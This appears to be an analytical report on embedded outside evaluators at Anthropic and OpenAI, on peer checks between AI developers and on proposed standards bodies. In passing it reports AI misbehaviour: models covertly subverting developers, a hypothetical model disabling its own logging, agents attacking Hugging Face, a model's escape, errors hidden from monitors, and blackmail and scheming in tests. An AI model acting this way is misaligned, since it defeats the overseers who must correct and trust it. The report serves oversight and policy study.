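Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access. (Mowshowitz also writes as thezvi.)

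| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR; SecureBio and Faculty, with narrower access | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
| Duration | No end date reported for METR | Four months for Apollo |
| Open to them | METR: internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them, and conversations with staff | Apollo: selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI authorises |
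| Closed to them | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; material OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic pays Accenture, Faculty's owner | METR takes none; no terms reported for the others |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR can object publicly | OpenAI can seek removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
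| Publication | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
| Power over decisions | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds details of the models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team has to keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team cannot ask most of its own organisation for a second opinion.

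Anthropic plans to offer evaluators one of three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, they carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is working at this level on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
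- At the highest level, which only METR has reached, they also get access like an employee's.

OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different subject. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, and has provisionally agreed to assess the company's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

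Goodfire will publish some findings, but it will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI's claims the way they might count Apollo's or METR's reports.

### One claim through Apollo's agreement

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use looks like the simplest, since one clear example would refute it.

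Apollo first has to settle what the claim covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure while using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The claim is already false for that model if those failures count as subversion, but it might still be true if subversion requires an attempt to hide something or weaken a safeguard. The answer also depends on the agreed period and models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a narrow reading of "internal use" could exclude the best-known case.

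Next, Apollo needs records, and OpenAI has promised it access to monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged, records of how staff intervened in training, and researchers who can explain them. If the flagged cases include a model trying to switch off its own monitor, Apollo can reject the claim. Otherwise, Apollo's conclusion depends largely on how many such attempts the monitors would have missed.

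Suppose, with invented numbers, that models attempted subversion five times in the period Apollo studies. If the monitors catch each attempt with a probability of 60%, the chance that they caught none is

0.4⁵ ≈ 1%.

If they catch each one with a probability of only 10%, that chance is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

An empty file would be strong evidence that there had not been five attempts in the first case, but hardly any evidence in the second. The lower figure is plausible, because a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors when OpenAI had told the model to hide them. Apollo can therefore conclude little about internal use until it tests whether monitors can detect subversion. If OpenAI allowed it, Apollo could also read a random sample of sessions that no monitor had flagged.

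Apollo may learn something important from a conversation instead. It cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Imagine that an engineer tells Apollo that a model once disabled the logging of its own work, and that the team dismissed the alert as a software fault. There are three possible outcomes:

1. Apollo finds the alert in the records. It has then established the fact itself and can report it, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details.
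2. Apollo finds no record but OpenAI attests that the event happened. Apollo can publish it.
3. Apollo finds no record and OpenAI declines to attest. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

A reader who learns of a refusal cannot tell whether the engineer was mistaken, the details were secret, or the story was true and embarrassing. Knowing about the refusal is still useful, because it gives the reader reason to avoid a reassuring conclusion and gives OpenAI some reason to attest when it can.

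If Apollo finds nothing, the most it could honestly publish is that it saw no attempted subversion in the records of certain models over a certain period, with an estimate of what the monitors might have missed. That is much narrower than the claim it set out to test. OpenAI could also remove some of the evidence behind the conclusion, though Apollo could say how much that mattered.

Apollo may need more than records to do this well. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators will need white-box access to deal with models that recognise tests and behave differently during them, because a model's written reasoning may not mention that it has noticed the test. At OpenAI, according to UA.News, Apollo will get code, data, the results of RL runs and the ability to query checkpoints.

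### Cotra's case for evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that developers' claims are ready for this kind of test. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' public claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence first, by forming hypotheses about the danger and finding creative ways to test them, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can.

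She gives three reasons for publishing it. First, developers mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for a rival to copy a method and test it. Second, scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress, could join the discussion. Third, readers could judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

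The claim about internal use supports part of her argument, since Apollo has to define subversion and measure the monitors before it can test anything. The claim that demanding tests do not elicit subversion has a similar problem. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model. An evaluator can check whether the model can fool the test, or can plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. Redwood's author argues that current work of either kind gives only weak support. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, likewise observes that calls for embedded evaluation are growing but it is still unclear what makes an evaluation good.

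But there is also a case for Apollo's method. When a developer makes a claim, an evaluator can check whether it is wrong. Without one, an evaluator might publish evidence only for the company to say that none of it contradicts anything it promised. Working through a claim can also show that it is vague, and Apollo has said that it will list the questions it could not assess.

The main weakness of testing agreed claims is that evaluators may miss problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. In September, for example, OpenAI's monitors quickly noticed a model's escape, but the company took hours to stop the run. None of Apollo's four claims covers how fast OpenAI responds. METR's assignment at OpenAI is closer to what Cotra wants, because METR can set its own priorities within the RL run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI will use both methods, so Apollo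 could turn any problems METR finds into more precise claims.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's work on the report was separate from the embedded evaluations and had begun well before them. The report is nevertheless the best early example of what an evaluator with deep access can find and how much of it the public gets to see.

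METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its researchers. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who measured only public models could not have made the same estimate.

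METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

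METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded that this version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported. Readers cannot reach that conclusion by comparing the two organizations' headline figures, because Anthropic compared its research with and without AI, whereas METR compared the improvement of Anthropic's models in two periods.

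Anthropic had the right to redact the report and used it heavily. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. In one important finding, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

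McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up, which would make the danger worse. The second reason is a problem for Cotra's proposal, because an evaluator cannot always publish evidence of what is speeding up research without helping other developers do the same. Anthropic could still let a second, independent evaluator read the redacted passages and say whether METR's conclusions follow from them.

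Two weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic let METR publish conclusions that were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. That is some evidence that it will accept unwelcome findings, but it isn't a very hard test, because investors may be pleased to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety rules would be a harder test. Cotra thought the report pointed towards something like this, since on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy.

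### Altman's pledge and the three dismissals

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Many safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

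Apollo's terms support her criticism. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is authorised. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored would therefore have to do it with the company's knowledge. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this.

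OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list and seek official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

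Both descriptions can be accurate. Access to training data and unreleased checkpoints is deep, but the evaluators need permission to talk to OpenAI staff, which an employee usually would not, so OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but noted that the company linked them to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a developer can go further, though Anthropic gives that much access to only one organisation. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while Apollo can publish its own conclusions from its work at OpenAI.

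The criticism was sharper because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. A spokesperson said they were dismissed for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

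OpenAI disputed their account, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced the four agreements a few weeks later. The announcement shows that OpenAI had not abandoned outside evaluation, but not why it dismissed the three employees.

Both accounts could be true. If Balesni or Korbak gave an evaluator something OpenAI considered confidential, the company could call this mishandling information and they could call it helping with an investigation. An outsider would need to know what they shared, whether the evaluators were entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. Without those facts, the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to punish people for cooperating.

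They may discourage cooperation anyway. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were confused and "afraid to speak", and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has a grievance against OpenAI and was reporting what others had told him, so his account does not show how most employees feel. But staff can become cautious without being sure that the company punishes such contact. Korbak said in November that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

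### Independence and payment

Several critics, including David Sacks, consider METR too close to Anthropic. Clubic reports that they point to Anthropic's ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR also came. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it is funded by donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and by support from public bodies such as Britain's AISI. METR does accept free access to the companies' models, which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

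The criticism could mean that METR will protect Anthropic, or that the two share a tendency to see danger everywhere. METR's harsh review in May and its finding that the August risk report understated the acceleration are good evidence against the first concern but not the second, because both made the situation look more worrying than Anthropic's own documents had. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is better evidence against the second concern. Using an evaluator with a different background would address that concern better still.

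Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Claude and its safeguards. Accenture is harder to accuse of belonging to the safety movement, but it has a stronger commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

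Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture plainly does not meet that condition. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the first phase, which is in tension with its own requirement that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work, and thinks governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

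Independent funding would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but leave others. Someone would still have to choose the evaluators, and at present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. An evaluator's investments can also create a conflict, since someone who owned Anthropic shares could lose money by publishing an honest report. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* says that Apollo keeps people with a financial interest in a company off any evaluation of it.

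### Small teams with revocable access

Six people cannot watch everything a large AI company does. Companies are now turning to the same few organisations, and METR has to staff its work at OpenAI as well as its team at Anthropic. Anthropic gives newer evaluators less access until it knows they can keep secrets and have the skills for the job. That is reasonable, but it slows the growth of a field that already has too few experienced evaluators.

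Small teams can still be effective if they choose carefully what to examine. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack learned a lot in six days, with AI doing most of the reading, but they already knew roughly when the incident had happened and which agents had taken part. An embedded team looking for unreported problems has much more to search, and its AI assistants may miss the same things as the developer's monitors if both use similar models.

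Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it says the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI let their evaluators in voluntarily and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism, as METR acknowledged doing in its pilot.

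Public agreements give evaluators some protection against being quietly dropped. A company could leave METR's pilot without anyone hearing about it, but people would notice if Anthropic removed METR's six embedded staff, and Anthropic would have to explain why. Apollo's agreement protects it less because it lasts only four months. If that period began when OpenAI announced the agreement, it will end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI could then decline to renew, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Apollo's pilot had simply finished or Apollo had found something that OpenAI did not want it to pursue.

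## Checks by rival developers and claims about them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators they embed and could stop inviting them. In a peer check, a rival developer checks a company's claim instead. The rival is harder to accuse of favoritism, and it already has skilled staff, tests and comparable models. But its findings can be hard to interpret because it competes with the company it is judging. Developers may also make claims about their rivals to excuse weaker safeguards of their own, and these claims need checking too.

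### The tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company used the other's developer API, and each relaxed some safety filters on its own models that would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore show how the models behaved but give little evidence of how well the finished products were protected.

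For its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in more than a thousand long simulated conversations. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. OpenAI relied more on attacks its own testers had collected.

| Behaviour tested | Tested by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
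| Flattering users or agreeing too readily | Anthropic | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| Keeping to the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's training | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
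| Answering hard factual questions without browsing | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70% of them; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but invented more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Both companies had good reason to warn against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the software's tool-use format in about 6% of transcripts, which probably made them look less capable than they were. OpenAI reused some attacks that people had devised against OpenAI's own models, so Claude's good scores probably made it look safer than it was. Anthropic also could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, because OpenAI did not share it.

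The exercise is still better evidence than either company's tests of itself. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude followed instructions better than OpenAI's best models. Neither company gained by praising a competitor. The criticism is less impressive because it did the companies little harm. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results appeared, and could say that it had since improved on several of the faults.

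Peer checks of this kind cannot settle most safety justifications, which usually concern a model the public cannot use. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement for further tests. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a news item from a Chinese financial site, relays a report by The Information that the agreement would cover commercial models but not unreleased ones, and that neither company would keep the other's data. Accounts of its progress differ. The Information's article was headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, while Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations still under way in late September. Neither reported a signed agreement.

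Elon Musk proposed a more useful way to check a withheld model. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), he wanted four American developers (including OpenAI and Anthropic) and a few leading Chinese ones to let competitors test their unreleased models. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing this in April 2026, OpenAI could have tested Claude Mythos Preview before its chief executive described the warnings about the model as marketing.

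Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these take a lot of organising and each side has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would help more developers and spare companies from negotiating with one another.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

A developer can also warn its rivals without letting them run any tests. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that began in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), named six members in testimony to the US Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

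- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack and what traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

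A developer that found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model could tell its competitors before telling the public. The competitors could then partly check the warning by looking for the same ability in their own models. If Google and OpenAI had each found hacking skills like those of Mythos in models of similar size, Anthropic's claim would have been more plausible, even to people who never saw Mythos.

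Frontier Model Forum members share information voluntarily, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it doesn't give enough detail for outsiders to tell whether any warning changed what a rival did. In May 2026, the Forum was still asking for clearer legal protections to encourage companies to share more (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

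### Coordinated pausing

Nothing in the Forum's agreement obliges a member to act on a warning. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
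4. Researchers study the capability, and the developers put suitable precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

OpenAI roughly followed the first two steps in August 2026, when it warned about Astra and paused the work that did not meet its new controls. Under the scheme, OpenAI would then have notified Anthropic, Google and the other participants, and they would have had to pause "related" work. It would be difficult to decide what counts as related, because skill at hacking probably depends a lot on general skill at programming. The term could cover one training run devoted to cybersecurity or most of the work on a company's next model.

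The participants would also have needed a common test for when to resume. OpenAI's leaders decided that its safeguards were sufficient to release Astra. Anthropic could hardly have relied on that judgement to restart training on a different model with different safeguards.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The weaknesses in the last column are the most obvious ones.

| Version | What makes other developers pause | Weakness |
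|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore the pressure or keep a failed test to itself |
| Agreement | A promise among developers to pause under set conditions | Competition law may forbid it, and companies that have not signed carry on |
| Shared auditor | A promise to pause if one auditor finds a dangerous model at any participating company | One auditor's mistake can stop every participant |
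| Legal requirement | A law that requires tests and pauses | Companies in other countries may be free to continue |

False alarms matter more when one company's failed test stops several companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each carry out four rounds of tests a year, and that a round produces a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

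1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an independent second test had to confirm each alarm, and it wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, a round would lead to a mistaken pause only 0.5% of the time, and the yearly chance would fall to about 10%. However, the second test would delay pauses and could miss some real dangers. The developer that raised the alarm could limit the damage by pausing immediately while the others waited a few days for the second test.

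### Trade secrets and competition law

To confirm a developer's alarm, a rival would want the test questions, the transcripts and ideally the model, but these could also show the rival how to build a better product. The proposed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic addressed this risk by excluding unreleased models and forbidding either company to keep data. Those terms would also stop a rival from checking an alarm about an unreleased model. A third-party evaluator could protect secrets better than a direct exchange would, by looking at both companies' material and reporting only whether the alarm was justified.

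Competition law is a bigger obstacle to a joint pause. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could portray a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law gives some joint research only partial protection.

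Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for AI companies that want to share vulnerabilities. The 2014 statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, on capabilities or on when to release a model.

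The third step of coordinated pausing crosses that line if developers stop because they promised one another they would. A developer that hears a warning and decides for itself whether to stop faces less legal risk, since the legal advice is to keep decisions independent, but then no developer is obliged to stop. The companies could ask Congress to require the pause, or submit a narrow plan to the Justice Department, which has a procedure for reviewing business plans in advance.

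Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought the safety work his company was already doing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no exemption, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

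Developers seeking antitrust exemptions to work together on safety have had little encouragement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He feared that coordination could entrench the few leading companies. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

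Kanter's argument works for shared research and warnings, but it leaves open whether a company may agree with two competitors to delay their next models by three months. A company that guesses wrong could face an expensive lawsuit. Lawyers and businesses had not settled the question by 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such an agreement needed special protection.

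### What a rival gains by agreeing or disagreeing

Even when a peer check is legal, the rival doing the checking is biased. Suppose one developer announces that a danger obliges everyone to pause. A competitor about to release its own model would lose by agreeing, so it has reason to call the danger exaggerated. A competitor six months behind has reason to agree, because it could use the pause to catch up. A company with a similar unreleased model might also endorse the alarm, because that makes its own model sound powerful.

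Altman dismissed the warnings about Mythos Preview as marketing, but OpenAI's plan to restrict a similar model suggests the company took at least some of the danger seriously. Outsiders can learn more from how the two companies handled comparable models than from what their chief executives said about each other's models.

Agreement among the leaders can be self-serving as well. InfoCom reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies keep their advantage by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Gomez competes with those companies, so he too has an interest in the outcome. That doesn't refute his argument, but readers should look for evidence that neither side controls, such as whether a proposed rule would cost small developers more than large ones for the same reduction in risk.

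A rival's opinion is most informative when it goes against the rival's interests. If Google confirmed another developer's safety warning even though this obliged it to delay a model it was ready to sell, that would be strong evidence that the warning was right. The evidence would be even stronger if Google published the test so that others could repeat it.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope a shared standards body will help them avoid some of these problems. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three had been discussing one before Amodei published his September essay. Rubio-Licht traces the talks to the plan that Demis Hassabis published in July. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards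 body* (2026).

The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but by late September they planned to proceed without it, as Stan (2026) explained in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

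李, citing The Information, reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected to new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

The new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing before release and set rules for reporting incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. These last two tasks could help outsiders considerably, because each developer now decides for itself whether an auditor is good enough and what its own promises mean.

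The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, though some planners doubted that it had enough resources. The planners also had not agreed on how to define a frontier model. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

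This limits what SAFA could confirm about a rival. If OpenAI claimed that an open model from Meta had made OpenAI's own restrictions pointless, SAFA might have no test results for Meta's model. A body founded by three competitors would also have trouble persuading a fourth that its verdict was fair. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, although nobody had formally approached some of the candidates. She knows the subject very well, but if she took the post, she would advise the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor.

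SAFA would also need a way to make developers respond to its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wanted developers to have a duty to fix the faults testers find, and channels for reporting failures to the people they affect.

The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have launched it yet.

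### Policies that allow weaker safeguards because of a rival

A peer check can support a claim that danger requires caution. Developers have also prepared for the opposite claim, that a rival's carelessness makes their own caution less useful. OpenAI added a provision of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions. It would:

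- rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which in context means more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism as soon as it appeared. A reasonable argument for it is that if anyone can download a dangerous model, strict limits on an equivalent one may inconvenience legitimate users without stopping attackers. The conditions are also stricter than a simple promise to match competitors. But in this summary, OpenAI makes both the confirmation and the assessment itself, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

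In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, and the rewrite might change the provision. OpenAI's main announcements about Astra and its training pauses described tighter controls, not an adjustment to match a careless rival. Because OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, outsiders should be able to see if it uses the provision, unless it loosens a safeguard and gives some other reason.

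Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's condition depends on where it stands relative to its rivals, while OpenAI's depends on a rival's dangerous release. Anthropic could therefore continue without showing that any rival had been careless. If two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require either to pause, however dangerous both models were. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time.

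The policy still allows Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and the company delayed pretraining in November with competitors close behind. Outsiders would find it harder to recognise a case in which Anthropic relied on the exception. If the company kept training despite a danger, they would see only that it had not stopped, and could not tell whether it had judged the danger small or its lead too short.

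Stelling and colleagues found that several developers had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a record of each policy change and the reason for it, because otherwise readers cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a lower standard.

### If developer A blames developer B

Developer A might announce that it will relax its safeguards because developer B has released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To justify this, A would have to establish five things.

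| What A must show | Useful evidence | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| B's model is as dangerous as A's | The same tests on both models, with equal time and tools | A government institute or third-party evaluator with unrestricted versions of both |
| B's safeguards are weaker | Attempts to get harmful help from both public products; records of how B detects and bans abusers | Outside testers for the products; an evaluator inside B for the records |
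| Attackers can actually use B's model | Reports of misuse, and evidence that attackers can afford and operate it | Government agencies, victims, security companies and B |
| A's change would add little harm | A's records of blocked misuse, and an estimate of how many of those users could turn to B | An evaluator with access to A's records |
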